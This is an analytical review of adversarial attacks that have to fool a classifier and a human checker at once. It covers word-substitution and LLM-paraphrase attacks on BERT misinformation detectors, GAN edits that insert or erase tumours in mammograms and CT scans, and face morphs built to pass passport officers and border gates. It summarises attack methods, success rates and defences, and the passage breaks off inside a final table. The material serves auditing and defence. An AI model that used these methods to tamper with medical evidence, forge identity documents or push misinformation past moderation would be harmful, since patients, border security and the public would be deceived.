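An auditor can also build the requirements into the attack and measure how often it still works. Morris and colleagues did this with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They first asked people to rate whether its changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the minimum average of 4 that they proposed.

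The attack already required the new words and sentences to be similar enough to the old ones, as measured by language models. The researchers used human ratings to find stricter cut-offs, added a grammar checker, and called the result TFAdjusted. They ran both the original attack and TFAdjusted against BERT.

| | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Rotten Tomatoes sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
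| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, nearly all of it because the attacks had to preserve meaning. On the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, removing only the grammar checker raised success from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing only the rule about similar words raised it to 52.9%.

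TFAdjusted, the stricter attack, was also harder to spot. People sorting real sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the sentences were altered and people made both kinds of mistake equally often, those figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for TextFooler and 0.44 for TFAdjusted. The TextFooler value is close to the d′ of about 1.1 for Dyrmishi's participants against the same attack.

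Looser rules can also make one attack appear better than another. TextFooler's inventors had reported a higher success rate than an older attack, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues held both attacks to the same strict rules, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often (12.0% versus 10.6%), though it submitted about 4,400 versions of each text and TextFooler only 27. Success rates for text attacks are therefore comparable only when the attacks had to meet the same standard of stealth.

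Morris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. They leave open how the same classifiers would fare against good paraphrases, which a language model can now write on request.

### Rewrites by language models

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tested such rewrites on the BODEGA tasks. They allowed only 50 submissions per text, because a social network would notice a user who posted hundreds of versions of the same article.

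The TREPAT attack splits the text into short fragments and asks a language model to rephrase each one, for example in a more informal style. The simple version submits the rephrased text as it is. The full version breaks each rephrasing into separate edits, such as changing "rise of" to "surge in", and tries combinations of them, keeping the five most promising texts at each step.

The limit on submissions greatly affected the results. In the CheckThat! results, where submissions were unlimited, BERT-ATTACK changed BERT's decision on 96% of the partisan articles. With 50 submissions it changed none, because it used them all to find out which words mattered. The simple version of TREPAT changed 30%. One of the two TREPAT versions had or tied for the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier.

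The two versions also show how strongly the BODEGA score depends on the kind of text. Against BERT, the simple version changed more decisions than the full one in both of these tasks:

| | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, simple | 56% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.156 |
| Propaganda, full | 39% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.231 |
| Fact checking, simple | 64% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.378 |
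| Fact checking, full | 44% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.335 |

In propaganda recognition, the simple version scores lower, largely because it changes so many characters. This is a strange reason to lower the score, since readers will never compare the rewrite with the original. Loss of meaning is a better reason, but given the CheckThat! results, BLEURT's measure of it is not very reliable.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful alterations, one by TREPAT and one by the best older attack, without knowing which was which. Where the linguists had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The results for how natural the language sounded were close to even. They preferred TREPAT in 53% of cases for propaganda, 52% for rumours, 59% for partisan news and only 40% for fact checking, where it sometimes repeated information or put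 a phrase in the wrong place.

The judgements of naturalness are not very reliable, since the two linguists agreed on only 63% of the pairs for which both had a preference, and guessing would produce about 50%. The preferences also don't show whether either text would pass as genuine, because a linguist may prefer the less clumsy of two obvious fakes. The study included no unaltered texts, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

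The rewriting models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and newer ones would probably write more naturally. These small models also often replaced crude or inflammatory wording with euphemisms, which clashed with the style of the original. A propagandist would find that annoying and might well use a model that does this less.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared judgements from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with those of two people on 150 randomly chosen examples. The model agreed with each person (kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.63).

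That is encouraging, especially compared with BLEURT's performance at CheckThat! 2024. But the examples came from attacks that make language models hallucinate, and misinformation may be harder to judge. An average over 150 examples can also hide a weakness on one kind of alteration, such as GPT-4o's weakness on the least conspicuous altered photographs.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a language model may replace human annotators. An auditor could apply such a test to a few hundred altered claims, including many with the changed dates and names that BLEURT missed, before using a model to judge the rest. The judge should also be a different model from the one that writes the rewrites or guides the search, to avoid the problem the face audit had with its discriminator.

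Even a judge that passes has been checked only on meaning. An auditor would need a separate set of human answers to test whether a language model can predict which wording a moderator would find suspicious.

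## Mammograms: altered scans shown to radiologists

An attacker may edit a medical scan specifically to change its meaning, whereas an edit that changes a text's meaning usually spoils an attack on a misinformation classifier. Erasing a tumour from a mammogram, or adding one, could mislead both the diagnostic software and the radiologist. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered mammograms in this way, ran them through a diagnostic model and asked five radiologists which ones were fake.

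### Inserting and removing signs of cancer

The team used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The team trained a neural network on 80% of the patients and tested it on 10%, where its AUC was 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5).

They then trained two GANs, one to make cancerous images look healthy and one to do the reverse. Each generator learned to keep its output close to the original mammogram while making a discriminator assign it to the other class. The discriminator started as a copy of the diagnostic model, so the attack relied on access that an outsider might not have. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train on mammograms from elsewhere, but they didn't test this.

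Because GANs often become unstable on large images, the team shrank the mammograms, some of which measured 4096 × 3328 pixels, to 1728 × 1408 ("high resolution") and 1024 × 832 ("low resolution").

| | High resolution | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Images with cancer that the model caught | 44 of 74 | 43 of 74 |
| Of those, called healthy after alteration | 42 (95.5%) | 38 (88.4%) |
| Images without cancer that the model cleared | 319 of 364 | 303 of 364 |
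| Of those, called cancerous after alteration | 209 (65.5%) | 202 (66.7%) |
| Attack success rate | 251 of 363 (69.1%) | 240 of 346 (69.4%) |

The overall rate mostly reflects the healthy images, because there were far more of them. Removing cancer worked much more often than inserting it. Both rates depend on the decision threshold of 0.5, at which the model missed about 40% of the cancerous images before they were altered. A screening programme would probably choose a lower threshold, which would make removal harder and insertion easier.

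Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-resolution images were more likely to fool the model. They base this on the AUC for altered images, which was 0.94 at high resolution and 0.79 at low when each image's new appearance was treated as its true label. But the attack success rates were nearly the same at both resolutions. The AUC measures how well the model ranks all the images, including those it had originally misclassified, so a hospital can't use it to determine how many diagnoses would change at a given threshold.

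### Five radiologists, before and after training

All five radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and none had a background in machine learning. They labelled each image as real, not real or unsure, but did not give a diagnosis. After looking at 100 images that they knew were real, they judged another 100 real images without being told what the set contained. They then judged 436 images, about half of them altered.

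For training, the team showed the radiologists 100 real mammograms, each beside its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two, without explanation. The radiologists then judged 440 new images. The table gives the high-resolution results. It counts "unsure" answers about real images as false alarms because the published scores don't separate them, so the d′ values are approximate.

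| Radiologist (years of experience) | Detection rate, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 6% → 15% | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 35% → 51% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | under 1% → 3% | 2.2 → 1.9 |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 6% → 5% | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 39% → 35% | 0.1 → −0.2 |

The five radiologists varied widely in how well they detected altered scans, and experience doesn't explain the differences. Radiologist 4, with seven years of experience, did far better than Radiologist 2, with 13. Three of the five had a lower d′ than the computer science students who judged altered photographs with reference images, but the attacks were too different for a fair comparison.

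Zhou and colleagues say that the training helped the more experienced radiologists recognise altered images, with little or no loss in recognising real ones. The d′ values don't support this. Radiologist 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also rejected 16 points more of the real ones, which suggests that this radiologist had become more willing to flag any image. Radiologist 3 is the most likely exception, because the small fall in d′ depends on about six real images, some of which the radiologist may have marked "unsure". No comparison group took the second test without training, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results.

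Radiologist 2's false alarms after training are more worrying than they appear from the average. This radiologist flagged 72% of the altered images made to look cancerous, but also flagged 27 of the 39 real images with cancer (69%) as altered. The training may have taught Radiologist 2 to distrust signs of cancer in general. Zhou and colleagues consider extra false alarms fairly tolerable because these lead only to further checks. That may be true if the hospital repeats the scan promptly, but a radiologist who dismisses a real tumour as a forgery could delay treatment.

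The mix of images also affected false alarms. When all 100 images were real, Radiologist 4 recognised 60% of them as real, compared with 94% of the real images in the mixed set. Seeing some altered images may have helped this radiologist learn what to look for. Radiologists would get little such practice in a hospital, where altered scans would presumably be very rare.

Only Radiologists 1 and 2 judged the low-resolution images. Before training, their d′ values were about 1.8 and 0.9 at low resolution, compared with 1.0 and 0.4 at high resolution. Higher resolution therefore seems to have made the alterations harder to recognise without reducing the attack success rate. Radiologist 2's detection rate alone would have been misleading, because this radiologist caught fewer fakes at low resolution (31%) than at high resolution but also made far fewer false alarms (8%). Training didn't raise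 either radiologist's d′ at low resolution.

The study doesn't report which of the images that fooled the model also passed the radiologists. If the images in the reader study were like those in the model's test set, between 40% and 69% of the alterations would both fool the model and pass Radiologist 1. For Radiologist 4, the range would be 0% to 29%.

### Is the scan altered, and what is the diagnosis?

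If an attacker erases a tumour from a mammogram and the model outputs "no cancer", the model is wrong about the patient, who still has cancer. But if no sign of the tumour remains in the image, the model has classified the image correctly, and a better classifier would give the same answer.

It is unclear how many of Zhou's altered mammograms were like this. The generators may have drawn or erased tumours convincingly, or they may have learned quirks that matter only to the diagnostic model, since the discriminator began as a copy of it. The way to find out is to ask radiologists for a diagnosis as well as for their suspicions. Their answers to the two questions can combine in four ways:

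| | Diagnosis matches the original scan | Diagnosis matches the altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist accepts the scan as real** | Only the model errs, and the radiologist can overrule it | The radiologist and the model make the same mistake |
| **Radiologist suspects tampering** | The attack fails | The attack fails if the hospital repeats the scan |

The top right cell is the most dangerous. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist may easily catch an attack that uses faint noise, even if the noise is invisible, because the model's diagnosis no longer matches the scan. If the alteration changes the visible evidence, the radiologist and the model may agree on the wrong diagnosis, and then nothing prompts a second look.

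In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) set the opposite requirement, arguing that an attack reveals a meaningful weakness in the classifier only if the clinician's reading stays the same. Their attack redraws a chest X-ray with a diffusion model and adjusts the model's text instructions until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Clinical interpretation was unchanged for 95.9% of the altered images when the classifier tested for one disease, and for 73.8% when it tested for 15.

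In the remaining quarter of the 15-disease images, the classifier may have been responding to a change that the clinician also saw, so an auditor shouldn't count these as clear classifier errors. The attack on the 15-disease classifier was also harder because it had to make the classifier miss every disease present, so it may have needed larger alterations. Clinicians don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice, so some readings would probably have changed anyway. Having clinicians reread some unaltered images would give a baseline.

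### CT scans before and after a warning

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, asked radiologists to diagnose three-dimensional CT scans in which they had inserted or removed lung cancer. Their program cuts a small cube from the scan, blanks out the centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one GAN on cancerous nodules and another on harmless ones.

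Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered. Thirty had cancer inserted, 30 had it removed and 20 were unaltered. The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify fake nodules, and places where real ones had been removed, in 20 more scans, five of each kind.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the radiologists were deceived:

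| | Cancer inserted | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning, introduction | 99% | 94% |
| Before the warning, results section | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Before the warning, counts by patient | 89 of 90 (98.9%) | 81 of 90 (90.0%) |
| After the warning, introduction | 60% | 87% |
| After the warning, results section | 70% | 90% |

The counts by patient are the best guide to the first trial, because the 99.2% figure appears to include an AI model's diagnoses as well as those of the three radiologists. On unaltered scans, the radiologists missed cancer in only one of 30 readings and never reported cancer in a healthy patient, so the alterations caused nearly all of the wrong diagnoses. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removed nodule.

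On either set of figures, the warning helped radiologists spot inserted cancer much more than it helped them spot removed cancer. That seems plausible, since a removed tumour leaves nothing obvious to inspect. The radiologists recognised only two of 30 removals, and wrongly suspected a removal in five of 23 untouched places. They had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a radiologist so likely to be wrong might not report a suspicion.

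The drop after the warning is hard to interpret precisely because there were only 15 readings of each kind of scan, and the task had changed from diagnosing patients to spotting fakes. A cleaner test would ask two groups of radiologists to do both tasks and warn only one group.

Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder method, using software to paste ready-made tumours into healthy scans. One warned radiologist caught all ten of these fakes but also rejected three of ten real scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had mismatched noise. The GAN avoided these flaws by using the surrounding tissue as a guide.

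The program may use a cancer detection model to find the nodules it removes, but it doesn't design its alterations to fool any diagnostic classifier. It tampers with the evidence, whereas an adversarial example in the narrow sense exploits how a particular classifier processes evidence that is essentially unchanged. Tampering can still have a high attack success rate. An award-winning lung cancer model diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients with tumours inserted into their scans, and missed it in 26 of the 30 patients whose tumours the program had removed from the scans.

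The two problems need different remedies, because training a classifier to ignore faint noise would not restore an erased tumour. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners digitally sign each scan so that the radiologist's software can detect any later change. The standard file format already allowed this, but they had not seen a hospital imaging network use it.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

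Newer image generators take far less expertise to use than the GANs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made diseased chest X-rays by prompting commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists caught 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone and 34.0% of those based on a real, healthy X-ray. With a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, the d′ values are about 1.6 and 1.0. Adding disease to a real X-ray is close to what Zhou's team did, and the 34.0% detection rate falls within the range for that team's five radiologists.

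The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes another study, led by Mickael Tordjman, that tested how often radiologists notice fakes without a warning. Seventeen radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays, some generated by ChatGPT, and then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. According to the release, 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) explains that this figure is the share of radiologists who noticed, seven of the 17, not the share of fake images detected.

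Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists were 74.8% accurate on the ChatGPT images and 70% accurate on a second set from a specialised chest X-ray generator. If they made both kinds of mistake equally often, those figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and 1.0. Accuracy was again unrelated to years of experience.

Radiologists did somewhat better in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), identifying 86% of real X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, for a d′ of about 1.7. When they voted as a group, their accuracy rose to 96.7%, which suggests that a second opinion could help a lot. They spent an average of 28 seconds diagnosing a real X-ray but only eight seconds deciding whether one was real. An auditor who asks only about tampering is therefore studying a different kind of inspection from routine diagnosis.

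Some recent studies have asked about authenticity and disease separately, though not to test attacks. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated how real and how healthy brain scans looked. One AI method produced scans that often passed as real, while another method's scans were rated well for health. The choice of method could therefore depend on which rating is used.

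Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, erased lesions from mammograms to create extra training data. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real images on a five-point scale, first for realism and then for how healthy the marked tissue looked. The altered images scored slightly lower on both. But even the real images often scored only 2 or 3 for realism, partly because of low contrast and cropped tissue in the original dataset. Without them for comparison, readers might have taken the low scores as evidence that the alterations were conspicuous.

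In *LesionStudio* (2026), researchers inserted 30 lesions into emission tomography scans, which track a radioactive substance in the body. A physician found 26 of them but could not tell the inserted lesions from real ones (AUC 0.49, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 0.64). Most of the insertions therefore changed what the physician saw without looking fake, which is what makes tampering dangerous. The study tested only one physician, so it doesn't show how often others would be deceived.

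The newer studies mostly support the older results on stealth. They add little about efficacy, because Wang's, Tordjman's and Garcia's teams did not test whether their images would make a diagnostic classifier err. Pal and colleagues measured both the classifier's errors and the clinician's reading, but a clinician might read an altered X-ray the same way as the original and still doubt that it was genuine.

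## Passport photographs: morphed faces that must pass an officer and a gate

A *face morph* blends two people's photographs into one picture that resembles both, so that both may be able to travel on the same passport. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual attack. An applicant with no criminal record submits the morph, and an officer compares it with the applicant. Later a second person, often a criminal, presents the passport at an automatic border gate, where software compares the morph with a live picture.

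The gate's software is a classifier that decides whether two pictures show the same person. Efficacy is how reliably the software accepts the second person, and stealth is how likely the officer is to accept the photograph. The passport is genuine, so checking it for forgery won't expose the fraud. Nobody knows how common morphs are, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025). The known cases were discovered during ordinary border and immigration work.

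### Resemblance to two people

A morph has no single original, so minimal alteration in the earlier sense doesn't apply. An auditor needs to measure how strongly the morph resembles each of the two people, because a small pixel distance from the applicant's photograph is weak evidence that the gate will accept the second person. Unlike most of the operators in the earlier cases, the officer may also be able to compare the image with the applicant at the counter.

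The *blending weight* is the second person's share of the photograph. The two people contribute equally at 0.5. Di Domenico and colleagues say that attackers typically use 0.3, because an officer is then less likely to notice differences from the applicant. The lower weight also makes the photograph a weaker match with the second person at the gate.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 morphs at each of three weights:

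| Second person's share | Officer accepts | Gate accepts the second person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 90 | 40 | 37 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The equal blend is the greatest threat here, even though officers reject 40 of the 100. Suppose a briefing makes the officers more suspicious, and they accept only 20 of the equal blends and 70 of the 30% blends. The number that pass both checks might fall to 17 for the equal blend and 29 for the 30% blend, which would make the 30% blend the greater threat. An auditor who tested only equal blends would overestimate the briefing's effect.

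### Counting matches with both people

The standard efficacy measure is the *mated morph presentation match rate* (MMPMR), the share of morphs that face recognition software matches with every person whose face was used to make them. The software declares a match when its similarity score exceeds a threshold.

A gate may take several pictures of each traveller, so the auditor must decide how many have to match. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) describes three existing measures. One version of the MMPMR requires one matching picture per person. Another multiplies the two people's match rates. The *fully mated* rate (FMMPMR) requires every picture of both people to match.

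Ferrara and colleagues instead propose a table called the *morphing attack potential* (MAP). Each cell gives the share of morphs that match both people in at least r pictures each, on at least c face recognition systems. The example below uses four invented morphs, tested on two systems with three live pictures of each person. Its entries are the numbers of matching pictures for the applicant and the second person.

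| Morph | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

On system A, morphs 1, 2 and 4 match each person at least once, so the MMPMR is 75%. Multiplying the match rates gives an average of 44%. Only morph 1 matches in every picture, so the FMMPMR is 25%. The MAP for both systems is:

| Matching pictures required | At least one system | Both systems |
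|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |

This table counts a system only if it matches the morph to both people, which seems to be what Ferrara and colleagues intend. Their printed formula counts the systems separately for each person. Under that formula, Morph 3 would also count and the top left cell would rise to 100%, although neither system matches Morph 3 to both people. The looser count could make sense if the passport office and the gate used different software, but an auditor should state which count the results use.

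The international standard ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (first edition, August 2025), establishes MAP as the measure of how well a class of morphing attacks deceives one or more biometric systems. The standard covers iris and finger images as well as faces.

None of these measures includes the officer's decision. They require software to match the photograph to the applicant, which matters because the applicant may have to travel on the same passport for years, as Di Domenico and colleagues point out. But software and officers may disagree about a photograph. A joint success rate would count the morphs that an officer accepts from the applicant and that the gate then matches to the second person.

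### What favouring the applicant costs at the gate

Ferrara and colleagues calculated the MAP for 5,748 morphs of 150 people, using ten pictures of each person from a simulated gate. They tested four publicly available face recognition systems. They set each threshold so that the system wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people, following guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency.

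| Matching pictures required | Weight | At least one system | At least two systems | All four systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.5 | 53.5% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3 | 25.8% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 33.0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.3 | 13.9% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 10.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Equal blends matched both people on at least one system about twice as often as blends with a weight of 0.3. Printing and scanning the photographs made little difference. With one picture and one system, the rate was 40.5% for digital morphs and 39.1% for printed ones.

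The figures probably understate the danger at a real gate. The Frontex guidelines say that a system should reject fewer than 5% of honest travellers. One of the four systems rejected 6% of genuine comparisons, and the other three rejected 28% to 31%. A system that often fails to recognise people in their own photographs will also reject many morphs. The effect is largest in the column for all four systems, because one poor system is enough to lower those figures. Ferrara and colleagues recommend using only systems that meet the requirement.

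No officer judged these morphs, so the study measures how much a weight of 0.3 reduces the attacker's chance of passing the gate, but not how much it improves the chance of getting the morph past an officer.

### Students in the role of passport inspectors

*Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) shows the gain in an experiment with 28 people, recruited through a university psychology department, who acted as passport inspectors at an airport. Each participant saw 49 pairs of pictures, each with a traveller beside a passport photograph, and decided whether the two matched. The passport photograph contained 100%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% or 0% of the traveller's face. The researchers did not tell participants about morphs.

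Participants accepted 91% of the genuine photographs, 68% of the 50/50 blends and 8% of the photographs of someone else. The acceptance rates for blends with 90% or 70% of the traveller's face did not differ significantly from the rate for genuine photographs, but acceptance fell significantly at 50% and again at 30%.

A photograph with 70% of the applicant's face was about as credible as a genuine one when participants compared it with the applicant, though a study this small could miss a modest difference. The trade-off is that such a photograph contains only 30% of the second person's face, and at that level people accepted a match less often than they did with an equal blend.

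Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, point out that the experiment compared each morph with only one of the two people whose faces it combined. If participants had also accepted 68% of the equal blends as the other person, the share accepted as both could have been from 36% to 68%.

In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues told another 42 people about morphs, showed them examples and let them answer "morph". This group accepted only 21% of the equal blends as matches. They still made few errors on unaltered photographs, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything. They also accepted 70% blends significantly less often than 90% blends, so the briefing made even a morph weighted towards the applicant's face riskier to submit.

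Participants spotted between 14% and 100% of the equal blends. Overall skill at matching unaltered faces did not significantly predict how many morphs a participant spotted, but those who were better at noticing that two pictures showed different people tended to spot more (correlation 0.36).

Robertson and colleagues also tried the attack on a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone that unlocked by face recognition. It accepted 27% of attempts when the stored picture was an equal blend of the user and someone else. It accepted 92% when the picture showed only the user, and none when the picture showed only the other person. The phone resisted blends partly because it was strict enough to reject its rightful users 8% of the time, and a busy border gate could not reject rightful travellers that often.

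The large effect of the briefing may not carry over to better morphs. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their morphs had visible flaws, such as the faint outline of another face, and they had told participants to look for these. Kramer and colleagues used more realistic morphs and found that people were poor at spotting them and that training did not significantly improve their performance.

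### Border guards, passport staff and face examiners

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested professional identity checkers from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees. In one task, 469 professionals compared 400 pairs of pictures, one trusted and one questionable, and decided whether the questionable one was a morph. In the other, 410 professionals judged 180 single photographs. All the morphs were equal blends of people who looked alike, so the study can't show how the blending weight affects professionals.

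| Line of work | Participants, pairs task | Accuracy, pairs | Accuracy, single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Other professionals | 84 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
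| ID experts | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

The paper reports identical figures for border guards and "other", which may be a copying error. The group averages also aren't quite consistent with the overall accuracy it reports for professionals (64.1% for pairs and 59.0% for single photographs).

A bigger problem is that most of the images were morphs, including 120 of the 180 in the single-photograph task. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, but their overall figures for this task fit the plain share of correct answers. By that measure, someone who called every photograph a morph would score 66.7%, higher than the average of any professional group. In the pairs task, the paper's breakdown lists 384 pairs with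 a morph and 16 without, so the same person would score 96%.

The separate error rates are more useful. These are for morphs that the researchers had not retouched:

| Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, digital | 60.9% | 36.6% | 0.62 |
| Single photographs, digital | 61.6% | 45.3% | 0.41 |
| Single photographs, printed and scanned | 67.8% | 60.0% | 0.21 |

The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from average rates, and the false-alarm rate for pairs seems to be based on only 16 pairs per participant. Still, the professionals clearly found it hard to tell morphs from genuine photographs. They caught more morphs when the photographs had been printed and scanned, but only because they flagged more photographs of both kinds. Retouching the morphs to remove visible flaws changed the detection rate by less than four percentage points in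 either task.

Long training in comparing faces didn't seem to help. In the pairs task, accuracy did not differ significantly with the amount of training. For single photographs it did differ (p = 0.018), though Godage and colleagues call the difference insignificant, which most researchers would not. Accuracy followed no steady pattern. It was 58.0% for people with no training, 62.5% for those with six to 12 months and 56.9% for those with more than five years. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for spotting morphs, so these results concern more general training.

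Face comparison experts did significantly better than the other professionals on pairs. Without a false-alarm rate for each group, we can't tell whether they were better at recognising morphs or just more willing to flag them.

The same doubt applies to the effect of practice. Accuracy rose from 57.5% over the first hundred pairs to 69.5% over the last hundred, and Godage and colleagues take this as a reason to train officers on many examples. But the website showed participants their scores during the test, and nearly every pair contained a morph, so anyone who learned to answer "morph" more often would have improved. The pairs also showed the same 48 people repeatedly. In the single-photograph task, where a third of the images were genuine, the researchers could not conclude that practice helped.

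### The error rates used to compare software detectors

As with ordinary photographs, software inspection is a separate criterion from human inspection. *Single-image detectors* examine only the suspect photograph, while *differential detectors* compare it with a trusted picture, such as one taken at the gate. On the digital pairs in the study by Godage and colleagues, one differential detector caught every morph and wrongly flagged 4.2% of genuine photographs, while another flagged every photograph, whether morphed or genuine.

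Researchers describe these results with two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of morphs that the detector misses, or 100% minus the detection rate. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the false-alarm rate. A fair comparison holds one rate constant, for example by reporting the share of morphs missed at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some papers instead give the *equal error rate*, the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

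The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests morph detectors on images their developers have never seen, and has published the results since 2019. Ngan and Grother of NIST report that single-image detectors can be effective against morphs from a program they were trained on, but are often very poor against unfamiliar kinds. Differential detectors are more consistent because they usually compare identities instead of looking for traces of a particular program.

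In 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported Ngan's assessment that a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. That gives a d′ of about 2.9, far above the professionals' 0.62, although the detector and the professionals were tested on different images. Single-image detectors still had trouble with new kinds of morph.

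Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when morphs are rare. If ten of 100,000 travellers carried a morphed passport, the detector would flag about seven of them, along with about 1,000 honest travellers. Ngan suggested that agencies could run such detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

A differential detector may do worse in the passport office than at the gate, because the trusted picture there shows the applicant. Di Domenico and colleagues found that all four detectors they tested made more errors as the two faces became more alike. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) proposes a newer detector. On one dataset, its best version had an equal error rate of 11% when the trusted picture showed the applicant and 1.1% when it showed the second person. Making a morph look more like the applicant may therefore help it get past the passport office's software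 as well as the officer.

### NIST's 2025 guidance

Ngan and Grother advise agencies that plan to use these detectors to set the threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of cases staff can investigate. For example, an office that receives 5,000 applications a day and can investigate 25 false alarms needs a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or less. If the risk is higher, the office can lower the threshold to catch more morphs, but it will need more investigators.

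At a gate, false alarms from the morph detector add to those from face recognition. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might make face recognition slightly less strict to compensate, at the risk of admitting more impostors. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries whose officials take the photograph in person.

When a detector flags a photograph, the recommended response is for an investigator to look for visible flaws and for scars, moles or ear shapes that differ between pictures. The investigator can also use face recognition to compare the photograph with the applicant's earlier photographs or a new live picture. An unusually low similarity score may indicate a morph, but ageing, injury or a poor image can also lower it.

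Human review may be a weak check on the software. If the investigators at the gate were only as accurate as the professionals who judged digital pairs, and erred independently of the detector, they would confirm about four of the seven flagged morphs and wrongly reject about 366 of the 1,000 honest travellers. Investigators with more time, earlier photographs and a new live picture should do better, but Godage and colleagues did not test those conditions.

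According to Ngan and Grother, one of the most effective defences is to keep morphs out of passports. An official can take the photograph in person, or a certified photographer can send it directly to the passport agency, so the applicant has no chance to alter it.

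## Reporting efficacy and stealth as one audit result

The table compares how the main studies measured efficacy and stealth in each of eight cases where a classifier and a person may both judge the same altered input. The last case is passport photographs.

| Case | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees | Efficacy measure | Stealth measure | People tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
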